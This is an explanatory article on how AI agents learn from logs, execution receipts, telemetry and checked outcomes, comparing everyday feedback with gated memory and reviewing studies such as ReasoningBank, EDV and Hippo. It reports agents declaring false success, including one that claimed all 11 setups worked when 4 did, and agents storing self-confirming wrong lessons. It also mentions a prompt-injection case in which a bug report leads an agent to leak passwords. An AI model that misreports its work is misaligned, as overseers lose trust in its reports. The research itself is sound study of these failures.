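# How AI agents can learn from audit logs, execution receipts and verified outcomes

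## What an agent's actions leave on record

AI agents that run software, answer support tickets or change live computer systems leave records of what they did and what followed. An agent can learn from these records because they show where its expectations were wrong, and people can use them to review its work. Both uses depend on accurate records, but a single action usually leaves several records, and they often conflict.

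### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to reach a goal. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out that it cannot open a file, run a command or check whether the command worked. A separate program, called the harness, does these things. The harness gives the model a list of available tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and inputs. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The harness ends the loop when the model makes no more tool calls.

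*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, traces the path from a request to a real effect. The model interprets the user's request together with whatever else is in its context, such as retrieved documents and earlier notes, and proposes a series of actions. These may pass through permission checks before a tool changes something outside the model, such as a file, a running process or a cloud service. The model then uses the output to plan its next actions. Because the model decides much of this sequence while it runs, people need a record of the run to work out afterwards what the agent did. They can't work it out by reading the program's code, as they could with an ordinary script.

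The harness usually writes the record of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls the full version a transcript, which includes every output, tool call and intermediate result. An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions kept for later review. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as "a chronological record of system activities". A complete log can still leave out what a reviewer most wants to know. Chen and colleagues imagine a developer's agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions, then copies out the developer's passwords and deletes the project's history. The log would show a series of permitted tool calls.

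An agent's log matters more when the agent has more freedom to act. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, has two modes. In review mode, the agent proposes each action and a person approves it. In autonomous mode, it carries out pre-approved kinds of action by itself, so people may first learn of a change from the log.

### Notes and weights

Experience can change what an agent does later in two lasting ways. The agent can write notes and read them later, or a developer can train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. An agent memory is a store of such notes, and using it leaves the weights unchanged.

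*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares how hard it is to write, read and undo a lesson in the two. A note is easy to write, and a person can read it, correct it, keep its earlier versions or delete it without changing anything else. Reading is the hardest part, because the harness has to find the right note among many every time and put it in front of the model. The model doesn't see a note that the search ranks too low, and as the store grows, stale and contradictory entries make the useful ones harder to find. Tidying the store is also risky, since a summary can overwrite the evidence it came from.

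Once training has built a lesson into a model's weights, the model applies it without looking anything up, and may apply it to cases quite unlike the original. But training takes computation and suitable examples, and it spreads the lesson across many weights, so it is hard to tell where the lesson is stored, when it should expire or what evidence produced it. Repeated training can also erase older abilities or turn one of the agent's mistakes into a habit.

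*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes external notes as inspectable and "in principle" reversible. Deleting a bad note, however, does not undo the actions an agent took while relying on it. The survey adds that an agent that can write and update notes, but cannot validate, audit and forget them, builds up risk even as its task scores rise.

Agents of this sort are already on sale. In June 2026, AWS announced on its *What's new* page that its DevOps Agent now recalls patterns from past investigations, such as recurring causes of faults. Three days later, AWS announced that users could send the agent feedback on the accuracy of a finished investigation. Microsoft writes that its own agent "remembers what worked last time", which is possible only if something has established what worked.

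### Five records of one action

Five kinds of record bear on that question, and people easily take one for another.

Before acting, an agent can record a **prediction** of what it expects to happen. A prediction is most useful when it names a quantity, a threshold and where to look. *Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, gives an example from the electricity grid. After a command to a plant, the plant's controller should report the status "dispatched", and an independent meter should show at least 5 megawatts delivered. Each line of the prediction also specifies whose measurement will count. The prediction has to be on file before the action, because afterwards it is easy to describe almost any result as the expected one.

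**The agent's own report.** An agent usually ends a task by writing a message about what it did. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If no reservation exists, the report is a false success. The model writes the message from the results the harness returned, so an error in those results can end up in the report.

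**The acknowledgement.** A system that receives a command often replies before it has done the work. In HTTP, the web's basic protocol, the reply "202 Accepted" means that the server has accepted the request for processing but has not finished it. RFC 9110 (2022), the standard that defines the code, calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". The work may never happen, and HTTP has no way to send a corrected code later. Some tools print "success" at this point, even though the work isn't finished.

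An execution receipt is a signed record of one action, covering what someone requested and what the executing system says resulted. Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, list its minimum contents: an identifier for the request, who made it and with what inputs, the outcome claim, the identity of the signer, the signature and the time. The outcome claim distinguishes a receipt from a bare log entry, which shows only that the request took place. The outcome remains a claim even when signed. As Schrock points out, when the executing system signs a result, the signature identifies who made the statement, but the statement still comes from the party that acted. Depending on the design, the signer may be the agent, a gateway that its operator runs or the service on the receiving end, as *Notarized Agents* (2026) sets out. In *Tool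 Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs and the model never holds the key. None of these formats is a settled standard, and Morrow and Sogomonian's draft lapsed in October 2026.

Telemetry is the measurements that the operated system produces of itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains open telemetry tools, divides them into metrics, which are figures over a period, such as the share of requests that fail; logs, which are timestamped messages; and traces, which follow a single request from one service to the next. Telemetry does not depend on the agent's account of events, but it can measure the wrong thing. In OpenTelemetry's example, an online shop is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. A metric also does not record which action changed it.

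An outcome is verified when it is confirmed by a check that the acting agent neither wrote nor ran. No record on this list meets that standard automatically. Telemetry comes closest, if someone other than the agent chooses what to measure and takes the measurements.

### An example with three servers

Suppose an operations agent looks after three servers, A, B and C, which share traffic equally, and 4.0% of requests fail. The agent concludes that the timeout, which limits how long the servers wait for the database, is too short when the database is slow. It raises the timeout on all three servers and predicts that the failure rate will drop to under 1.0%. The servers read the setting only when they start, so the agent's command writes the new value and sends each server a restart instruction. The command returns "success", but only A and B restart. C keeps answering requests with the old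 timeout.

The failure rate falls to 0.9% on A and B but stays at 4.0% on C. With equal traffic, the overall rate is the average, (0.9 + 0.9 + 4.0) / 3, or about 1.9%.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Failed requests will fall from 4.0% to under 1.0% | Whether anything happened |
| Agent's own report | The timeout is changed on all three servers | Whether each server took the change |
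| Acknowledgement | "Success" | Whether the servers restarted |
| Execution receipts | A and B: restarted with the new timeout. C: new value written, restart failed | Whether fewer requests fail |
| Telemetry | Overall 1.9%; A 0.9%, B 0.9%, C 4.0% | Why C differs |

Morrow and Sogomonian describe nearly the same fault in an industrial control system. A service fails to restart after a configuration change, but whoever issued the command still receives a confirmation of success, because the confirmation covers only the sending of the command. They propose a receipt tied to the step that checks the restart. How useful the receipt is depends on which step it covers. If the three servers had signed only for the arrival of the command, the agent would hold three valid receipts reading "success".

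What the agent now writes in its memory depends on which records it consults.

If the agent relies on its own report, it stores "the change worked". Server C keeps failing 4% of requests, and nobody investigates. The next time a similar fault appears, the agent makes the same change and again stops checking when it sees the word "success". The note will be hard to find and remove later because it is correct for two of the three servers.

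If the agent looks only at the overall rate, it stores "the change does not work well". This conclusion does more damage, though it looks more rigorous because the prediction was under 1.0% and the result is 1.9%. The agent may undo the change, which would send A and B back to 4.0%, or pass over a good fix the next time it needs one. An average of 1.9% could mean either that the new timeout helped a little everywhere, with each server at 1.9%, or that it helped a great deal on two servers and never reached the third.

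With all the records together, the agent can store the lesson "the fix works where it was applied, but one server still has the old setting". The obvious next step is to restart C and measure again. This lesson also happens to have better support than the other two, because C handled the same share of traffic over the same period with the old setting, and its failure rate did not change. So a quiet period at the database is unlikely to explain the improvement on A and B. Still, one unchanged server is weak evidence, and the fix might not hold on a busier day. A careful note would therefore include its provenance (who or what produced it, from which evidence, and when) so that a later reader could check it.

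Records can also be missing. If C had sent neither a receipt nor any measurements, the agent could not have known whether the change had reached C. Schrock's proposal has a separate state for this, "indeterminate", which counts as neither success nor failure. Under it, the agent must not blindly repeat the action, because the first attempt may have gone through. Setting a timeout twice is harmless, but repeating a payment sends the money twice.

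The same choice arises when developers train the agent on the experience. A developer who rewarded the agent each time a command returned "success" would teach it the first lesson, and could not remove that lesson later by deleting an entry.

Partial changes of this kind cost companies money before agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes one case. In late July 2012 Knight, a broker, installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its share orders to market. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth still had an old function that sent order after order without counting the shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes it produced over 4 million trades, and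 Knight lost more than $460 million. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the server. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Because the mistake was human, the case is little guide to how an agent would have fared, but Knight did have evidence in its inboxes that the installation was incomplete before the first bad trade.

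There are three competing views on how an agent should draw sound lessons from records like these. The first is that ordinary feedback is enough, because the agent can act, read the result and correct itself as it goes. The second is stricter and holds that a lesson should enter memory only after a check outside the agent has confirmed it. Supporters of the third care most about the people who rely on the agent's work, and want signed receipts that a customer or an auditor can check without trusting the company that runs the agent. Their supporters disagree about whether an agent can tell that its own action worked, whether comparing predictions with outcomes makes the agent any better, and how unverified results affect a memory over time. They also disagree about whether a signature makes a record true, what happens when the record is also used as the reward, and who may write, read, correct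 and delete the record.

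## The case for learning from ordinary feedback

An agent without a memory can work out a difficult customer request today and start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) opens with this problem and argues that the evidence needed to avoid it is usually already available. Customers accept or reject proposed solutions, workers edit the agent's drafts before sending them, and finished documents pass or fail their compliance checks. Ordinary work produces this information, so nobody has to hire an auditor or design a signed receipt to get it.

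Supporters of learning from everyday feedback accept that an agent will sometimes store a wrong lesson. They think it would lose more by waiting for independent confirmation, especially where the same problems return, because nobody has built an independent check for most tasks and the agent would store very few lessons. Li, Anderson and colleagues built an agent for running cloud applications. Their paper, *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), points out that the same root causes reappear throughout multi-year studies of outages. It also cites Google's estimate that a good playbook, meaning written instructions for handling a known fault, cuts repair time to about a third, a benefit an agent misses if it forgets each incident.

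Supporters mostly want the agent to keep its lessons as notes. Retraining is too costly for many organisations, partly because every update calls for a new round of safety tests. (Cursor, which makes a code editor, does train a model's weights on users' live reactions.)

### From retrying a task to judging one's own runs

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for learning from ordinary feedback. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), an agent that failed a task wrote a comment on what went wrong, then retried the task with that comment in view. Voyager (Wang et al.) played Minecraft and saved the programs that worked to reuse as skills. ExpeL (Zhao et al.) practised on a set of training tasks and drew general lessons from them, in plain language, to use on tasks it had not yet seen.

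*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns from past tasks without being told whether it succeeded. When the agent finishes a task, its underlying model reads the request, the list of actions and the final state of the web page, and labels the run a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. The model then writes up to three short notes on the strategy that worked or, after a failure, on the mistake and how to prevent it. When a new task arrives, the harness gives the agent the notes from the most similar past task.

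In one case, a shopper asked for the date of their first purchase on a site. The agent without a memory looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with notes went through the full order history and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites with built-in checks for whether a task succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, while the model processed about 4% more text per task. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 points. Notes from failures also helped. On the shopping tasks, the agent solved 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes from successes only, and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures.

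The most important result for the wider argument is that the agent gained over 10 points on the shopping tasks even though the judge's labels matched the true ones only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of known accuracy by flipping a fixed share of the true labels at random. Success rates were similar for judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and perfect labels gave the best result. The test covered one group of 187 tasks and one model.

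A likely reason for this tolerance is that many of the notes are useful under either label. Advice to check the full order history helps whether the model recorded it as a winning strategy or as a correction to a failed run. Yan and Lee, two of the researchers, restated the general case in a 2026 blog post, also titled *ReasoningBank*, writing that agents in long-running roles face "a critical limitation" if they can't learn from their successes and failures after deployment.

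### Ninety-seven banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues studied how much an agent can learn from feedback that contains more or less information. They used the banking tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In these tasks, an agent talks to a customer simulated by another model and makes changes in a bank's database. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the correct state.

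The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations per condition. The weights of the model, Mistral Large, stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline condition, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. In the second condition, it also had a memory, and after each conversation it was told only whether the outcome was right or wrong. In the third, it received the same verdict and, after a failure, the correct sequence of actions. The verdict corresponds to a customer confirming that a problem is solved, and the correction to an expert's review or a resolved ticket.

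| What the agent learned from | Conversations solved (of 388) | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 6.4% | 13 |
| Verdict only | 40 | 10.3% | 16 |
| Verdict, plus correction after a failure | 66 | 17.0% | 32 |

The verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. On the first attempt, before the memory could hold anything about the task, the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the fourth attempt, the agent with verdicts solved 14 tasks and the agent with corrections solved 23.

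Corrections helped more than verdicts with tasks that the baseline agent never solved. Of those 84 tasks, the agent with corrections solved 22 at least once, and the agent with verdicts solved 5. Verdicts mostly helped the agent repeat answers it had found itself, because a verdict can't supply a missing answer. After solving a task, the agent with verdicts solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues didn't test verdicts alone on that model because of the cost.

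The agent could write to memory only after a conversation had ended and it had received the verdict. If it tried to save a note earlier, the harness acknowledged the request but stored nothing, so that a confident mistake could not become a lesson before the outcome was known. After a success, the agent recorded one rule linking the customer's situation to the action that had resolved it. After a failure with only a verdict, it had to write a note limited to what to avoid, and its instructions stated that it did not know the correct answer and must not guess. After a failure with a correction, it had to copy the right actions word for word, and the harness rejected any rule that omitted a critical detail such as an amount or a product name.

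These rules are stricter than the phrase "ordinary feedback" suggests, and they bring the method close to the second view, in which a check outside the agent must confirm each lesson. The feedback was also better than anyone could expect in a real deployment. The benchmark compared the database with a known correct state, so every verdict and correction was guaranteed to be right. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They ran each condition once.

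Another concern is that the agent may simply have been storing answers. It met each task four times, and after a correction it could write down the right actions for that task. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time and that the notes also helped a second model. When Mistral Large read the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate rose to 28.9%, well above its rate with its own notes. But Mistral Large faced the same 97 tasks, so a list of answers would have helped it too.

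The first round of attempts is more informative because the harness ran every task once before repeating any, so tasks late in that round ran with notes from dozens of others already in memory. Those notes made no measurable difference. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback helps with repeated requests, but very little evidence that it helps with new ones.

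### Repairing live applications

Faults in cloud software recur, often in a slightly different form, so operations is a natural place to try the idea. Li and colleagues at the University of Washington built an agent called the Self-Defining Operator, which takes its feedback from the application. A person describes what counts as healthy for the application, and one model writes a set of health checks from that description. When a check keeps failing, a second model, the responder, investigates and makes repairs until every check passes.

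The responder then turns what it did into a playbook and a detector. The playbook explains how to recognise and repair the fault, with placeholders for the names of particular services. The detector is a short program that looks for signs of the same fault without calling a language model. If the fault occurs again in another service, the detector finds it and gives the responder the playbook.

To test this, Li and colleagues gave the agent 200 incidents in sequence, each created by injecting one or more faults into healthy applications. The agent fully resolved 65.4% of them, compared with 62.7% for the same agent without a memory. The gap is about five incidents, so chance could explain it. But as the playbooks accumulated, the agent became faster and cheaper to run than the version without them.

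In a separate test of speed, Li and colleagues let the agent build up its memory on 50 incidents, froze the memory, and then presented 30 new incidents with the same kinds of fault in different places. The memory cut the median time to resolution from 584 to 282 seconds (52%) and the amount of text processed from 5.4 million to 2.2 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It did not raise the share of incidents resolved, which was 60.0% with the memory and 63.3% without. On 30 further incidents with unfamiliar faults, the memory made no difference to the share resolved and raised median token use by about 18%, because the agent had to read and reject playbooks that did not apply.

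The form of the notes mattered a great deal, and simply keeping logs for an agent to search can make it perform worse. Li and colleagues also tried two simpler memories that kept the history of each past incident with a short summary. An agent that retrieved histories by similarity of wording resolved 59.4% of the 200 incidents, fewer than with no memory. An agent that read the summaries and chose which histories to use resolved only 31.8%. It tended to fix on the first history that looked relevant and keep pursuing that explanation after the evidence pointed to a different one.

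Feedback can also mislead when the agent decides for itself whether it has finished. In one experiment, an agent had to set up 11 applications from their source code. When it judged its own work, it declared success every time, but only 4 of the 11 applications passed an outside test. When a separate model ran the health checks, all 11 passed, though the average time more than doubled and token use more than tripled. The feedback in this system comes from everyday operation, but someone other than the agent doing the work has to define it.

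### Dreaming and outcomes

Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, includes both parts of this approach: learning from past runs and judging the work separately. Anthropic announced the two features in May 2026, in *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

The first, "dreaming", rewrites an agent's memory between tasks. While a session runs, the system only adds to its log, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains. *Dreams*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how a model reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries and adds patterns it has noticed, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.

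Dreaming leaves the original store unchanged. A developer can watch what the model reads and writes during the dream, then read the new store and use or discard it. Developers can also skip this review and let dreaming update the memory automatically. Anthropic writes that the model "verifies" the old entries but does not explain what it checks them against. A reviewer who reads only the finished notes would also struggle to verify them, since a plausible note may rest on a run that failed.

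The second feature, "outcomes", works within a single task. The developer writes a rubric, a list of specific criteria for the finished work. When the agent completes a draft, a grader checks it against the rubric and lists what is missing so the agent can revise. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* gives a default limit of three rounds, which the developer can change to any number up to 20. The grader receives the rubric and the work but none of the agent's reasoning, so the agent's justification of its work can't affect the verdict. Developers can read the grader's explanation of each verdict but not the reasoning that produced the verdict.

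Nowicki and Bhat's 2026 guide, *Outcomes*, illustrates the loop with a one-page brief about electric-car charging. The rubric required a company's net loss to come from its official annual or quarterly report. The agent first cited a news article, then a document from the regulator's website that turned out to be a press release. The grader rejected both drafts and passed the third.

They also warn that a grader's "default failure mode" is to approve everything. If a rubric asks only whether the brief covers a topic, the grader can skim the text and approve it. Asking for a particular figure makes the grader check the text for it. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader removes one source of bias, but both run on the same model with the same tools, so they may still miss the same errors. Users do most of their reviewing in advance, when they write the rubric, and Anthropic presents the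 outcomes feature as a way to avoid human review of each attempt.

Dreaming is still a research preview and outcomes is in beta, according to documentation that lists Anthropic's models up to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The published results are company claims. Anthropic reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests, and that completion rates rose about sixfold when Harvey, a legal AI company, tested dreaming. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate for Harvey's tests. If the starting rate was very low, most tasks could still be unfinished after a sixfold rise.

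### How often the feedback has to be right

All of this assumes that the feedback is right often enough for the good lessons to outweigh the bad ones. Supporters know that it will contain errors, but some have done more about them than others. Tablan and colleagues do not study noisy feedback. They leave it to other parts of their product, which rank notes by how well past use supports them and reconcile conflicts. Ouyang and colleagues consider their method robust, but suggest that stronger checks, human feedback or several judges could improve it.

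Research on training model weights gives their confidence some support. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable verdicts, describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to solve mathematics problems while the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Its score rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were wrong, so other models may not tolerate as many errors as Qwen2.5-7B did.

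Memory methods also vary in how well they tolerate wrong feedback. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a method called DeMem lost accuracy gradually as the experimenters flipped 10% and then 20% of its feedback. ReasoningBank did less well in *LiSA* (2026), by Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, a team that includes two of ReasoningBank's original authors. They adapted it to a guardrail, a filter that decides whether to allow or refuse what an agent is about to do, and scored the filter from 0 to 1 on how well it made both decisions. It scored 0.818 with no memory and 0.936 with ReasoningBank and accurate user reports. The score fell to 0.882 when 10% of the reports were wrong and to 0.857 when 20% were, which removed about two thirds of the gain.

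The results probably differ from those on the shopping tasks because the notes contain different things. A note from a shopping run often still contains a useful search strategy when the run is labeled wrongly. In a guardrail, the agent learns the label itself, so a wrong report becomes a rule to allow something harmful or refuse something harmless, and the agent may apply that rule to many later cases.

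Kim and colleagues' remedy is to withhold a general rule until enough cases support it. For each rule, the system counts the cases that agreed with it, *s*, and the cases that contradicted it, *c*. It then scores the rule with a deliberately low estimate of its reliability, a low percentile of the Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. At the 10th percentile, for example, a rule that no case has contradicted scores 0.32 with one supporting case and 0.81 with ten. The agent sees only the rules that score above a threshold. With 20% of reports wrong, the full system scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 without this filter.

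Counting works well against random errors, because a second mistake is unlikely to repeat the first. The simulated errors in these memory experiments were all random. Real feedback can be wrong in the same way every time, and then each repetition looks like further support. In the three-server example, the command returned "success" whether or not a server restarted. An agent that took that reply as its feedback would count every failed restart as evidence that the method works.

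## The case for checking every lesson before it is stored

Counting cases can't catch an error that repeats, so supporters of the second view want an admission gate, an external check that decides whether a proposed note may enter the agent's memory.

The main argument for checking lessons before storing them is that a wrong note does more harm than a wrong action. The action does its damage once, while the harness may retrieve the note for every similar task afterward. The agent that reads the note usually sees a few sentences of advice without a record of the run that produced them, so it has little to judge the advice by. It may also write further notes that build on that advice. Right after the run, a checker can still compare the lesson with the tool results and the task's rules.

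In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one bad note. They chose simulated customer-service tasks for which the harness had retrieved a note that human annotators knew to be wrong. They ran the tasks 60 times with the note, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version, leaving the other notes unchanged. With the bad note, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed 40% of its tasks. Without the note, it repeated the error in 30% of runs and completed 55% of its tasks. With the corrected note, it repeated the error in 20% and completed 65%. Because every case was chosen for having a bad note, these results don't show how often bad notes occur.

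### The self-confirmation trap

Zhu and colleagues worry most about an error they call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, approves of it when reflecting on the run, and stores the result as advice. In their example, a task forbids paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

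They count a note as a trap only if it recommends or justifies an action that the task's rules or the system's feedback show to be wrong. An accurate record of a failed attempt does not count, nor does an error that first appears when a model writes up the run.

The agent in the example received accurate feedback that the payment had failed, but it explained the failure incorrectly. A bare verdict of "failed" would not have prevented this mistake, so ordinary feedback may not be enough.

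The proposed remedy, EDV (execute, distill, verify), divides the work among three models. Only two attempt the task, twice each, without seeing each other's attempts. The third compares the four runs and proposes one to three lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies. The first two then separately check every proposed lesson against the records of all four runs. A lesson enters the memory only if both approve it. None of the models sees the correct answers.

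The review removed most of the incorrect lessons and some of the correct ones. Out of every 100 proposed lessons, human annotators judged 80 correct and 20 incorrect. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct ones and 2 of the incorrect ones. Keeping about 68 lessons at random would have left about 14 incorrect ones in memory.

In a separate comparison, annotators looked for traps in notes without knowing which method had produced each one. They found traps in 22% of the notes from an agent reflecting on a single run of its own, 16% of those from ReasoningBank, 11% of those from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs, and 5% of those from EDV. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many notes the annotators read, so readers can't tell how precise these rates are.

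The agent also did better with the cleaner memory. On airline, retail and telecom tasks not used to build the notes, it succeeded 76.4% of the time with no memory, 81.1% with the four-run ReasoningBank and 85.1% with EDV. These lessons carried over to new tasks of the same kind, unlike the notes from the banking experiment.

The final review before lessons are stored accounts for only part of EDV's gain. On the retail tasks, success rose from 82.2% with no memory to 88.6% with EDV, but it was still 87.1% when Zhu and colleagues left out that review. Most of the gain came from comparing several runs and having a separate model write the lessons. Adding a two-model review to the four-run ReasoningBank raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

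EDV's reviewers are also less independent than "verify" suggests. They are the same models that attempted the task, and they read the existing records without testing the lesson. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may keep a misconception from its own run, and that different models may share errors.

### When a correct answer teaches the wrong lesson

Checking only that a reliable grader has passed a run is not always enough to keep bad lessons out of storage. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this check would have failed. An agent had to find the software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, to which a user had contributed. The correct answer was "N/A", because no project qualified. The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no project exceeded the threshold.

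The harness later retrieved that note for three related tasks whose correct answers were named projects. The agent answered "N/A" to all three and failed all eight attempts at each. The advice is true when read literally, but it omits how to check whether any project qualifies, which was the only difficult part of the task.

A later version of the system wrote a different lesson, which was to open the list of the user's own projects, sort it by stars and check the counts. With that lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks, and at a fourth. Song and colleagues warn against reading too much into the contrast because they had made two changes, either of which could explain the better lesson. The new version hid the answer from the model that wrote the lessons and stopped treating lucky successes as examples to follow.

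In tests on the WebArena websites, a model acting as judge flagged 412 of the 7,937 runs that the official grader had passed, about 5%, as correct for the wrong reasons. Of those 412, 345 had given no final answer. Two people checked a sample of 200 passed runs, half of which the judge had flagged. When both people reached the same clear verdict, the judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

Hippo, the system that came out of this work, makes eight attempts at each task. It reflects on the attempts that failed or succeeded by luck, compares all eight, and merges the resulting lesson with related notes already in memory. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain pass-or-fail labels, success fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points depending on the website. The drop was largest on the map site, which had the most "N/A" cases. The replacement also removed the judge's written explanations of each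 failure, so the drop reflects the loss of both its verdicts and its explanations.

On WebArena, Hippo raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, from 64.2% to 72.9%, while ReasoningBank reached 64.4%. Hippo's judge had the answer key for these tasks, which a business would not have. On a set of 500 programming tasks where the judge had no key, the success rate still rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

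Song and colleagues also ran a long series of programming tasks in a fixed order. ReasoningBank helped at first, but its growing memory eventually made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 notes and Hippo held 83. Hippo then solved 82% of a set of unseen tasks, compared with 66% for a version that added new notes without merging or deleting old ones. Both versions drew their lessons from the same kind of comparison, so a good check before storage did not remove the need to merge and delete notes later.

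### Who does the checking

RSIAgent (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to do the work and a different one to check it. The system practises in unfamiliar software before it attempts a real task. In its standard setup, the open model GLM-5.3 carries out the exercises. Kimi-K3, also an open model, sets the exercises and, in a separate context, verifies the results. Like the grader in Anthropic's outcomes feature, the verifier sees the requirements and the finished work but none of the other model's reasoning. It also has no access to GLM-5.3's notes and logs.

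RSIAgent also controls the order in which lessons enter the memory. Up to four exercises run at once, each starting from the same copy of the memory. The harness discards any notes written before the verdicts arrive. The copies of GLM-5.3 that did the exercises then update the memory one at a time, each starting from the version the previous one left. This lets them correct contradictions with lessons already added from parallel exercises.

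With the resulting memory, the agent fully completed 35 of 82 desktop tasks, compared with 31 without the practice. On a second benchmark of professional work, it completed 34 of 67, compared with 33.

The verifier judges only the work. The model that did the exercise writes the notes, and nothing in the system approves their wording. Some of the failures happened because of this. In several runs, the agent had to fill in forms without all the information it needed. It stored rules that treated a missing-data marker as a valid answer or unavailable information as a "no", and later attempts followed those rules without looking for the missing facts. The verifier also passed some work that contained unsupported entries, and the model can base further notes on these wrong passes.

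In VerificAgent, a 2025 system for agents that use desktop software, experts supply the first notes, the agent adds more as it practises, and a person fact-checks the collection before deployment. An expert can spot a false statement about the software even when every model involved would accept it. The drawback is the amount of reading. After 400 tasks in Song and colleagues' experiment, someone checking the ReasoningBank memory would have had to read 665 notes.

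Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, use an experiment instead of a reviewer. Their system, Anchor, returns to the decision that prompted a note and calculates how likely the agent is to choose each available action with and without the note in view. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A note about a good decision must produce a difference of at least 0.05, and a note about a mistake at least 0.12.

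Anchor then checks the direction of the change. A note about a good decision must make that action more likely and leave it as the agent's first choice. A note about a mistake must make the action less likely or put a different action first.

Most of the 2,785 notes that Yin and colleagues examined barely changed the agent's choices. They tested the gate on 402 new household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with Qwen3.5-27B as the model:

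| Notes stored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Every proposed note | 73.4% |
| Notes that change behaviour enough | 74.9% |
| Notes that change it enough and in the right direction | 96.3% |

Nearly all of the gate's benefit came from the direction test. The full system stored 41% fewer notes than a system that kept every note.

Anchor's gate checks whether a note makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that its own model later rated good, or less likely to repeat one rated bad. It does not check whether the note is true. In the three-server example, the model could wrongly rate the restart command a complete success and write a note recommending it, and that note could pass. The method also needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. In ALFWorld it compared only the first token of each action,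 so it could not distinguish two actions that began with the same verb but involved different objects.

### What a strict gate costs

Most of the extra computation goes into producing runs to compare. EDV used 85% more tokens to build its memory than an agent reflecting on single runs, and the final review accounted for only about 5% of EDV's total. The need to repeat tasks is a larger obstacle. EDV attempts each task four times and Hippo eight, and RSIAgent needs an environment it can reset. Developers can arrange that in a test system, but an agent that has just issued a real refund can't issue it three more times to test its lessons.

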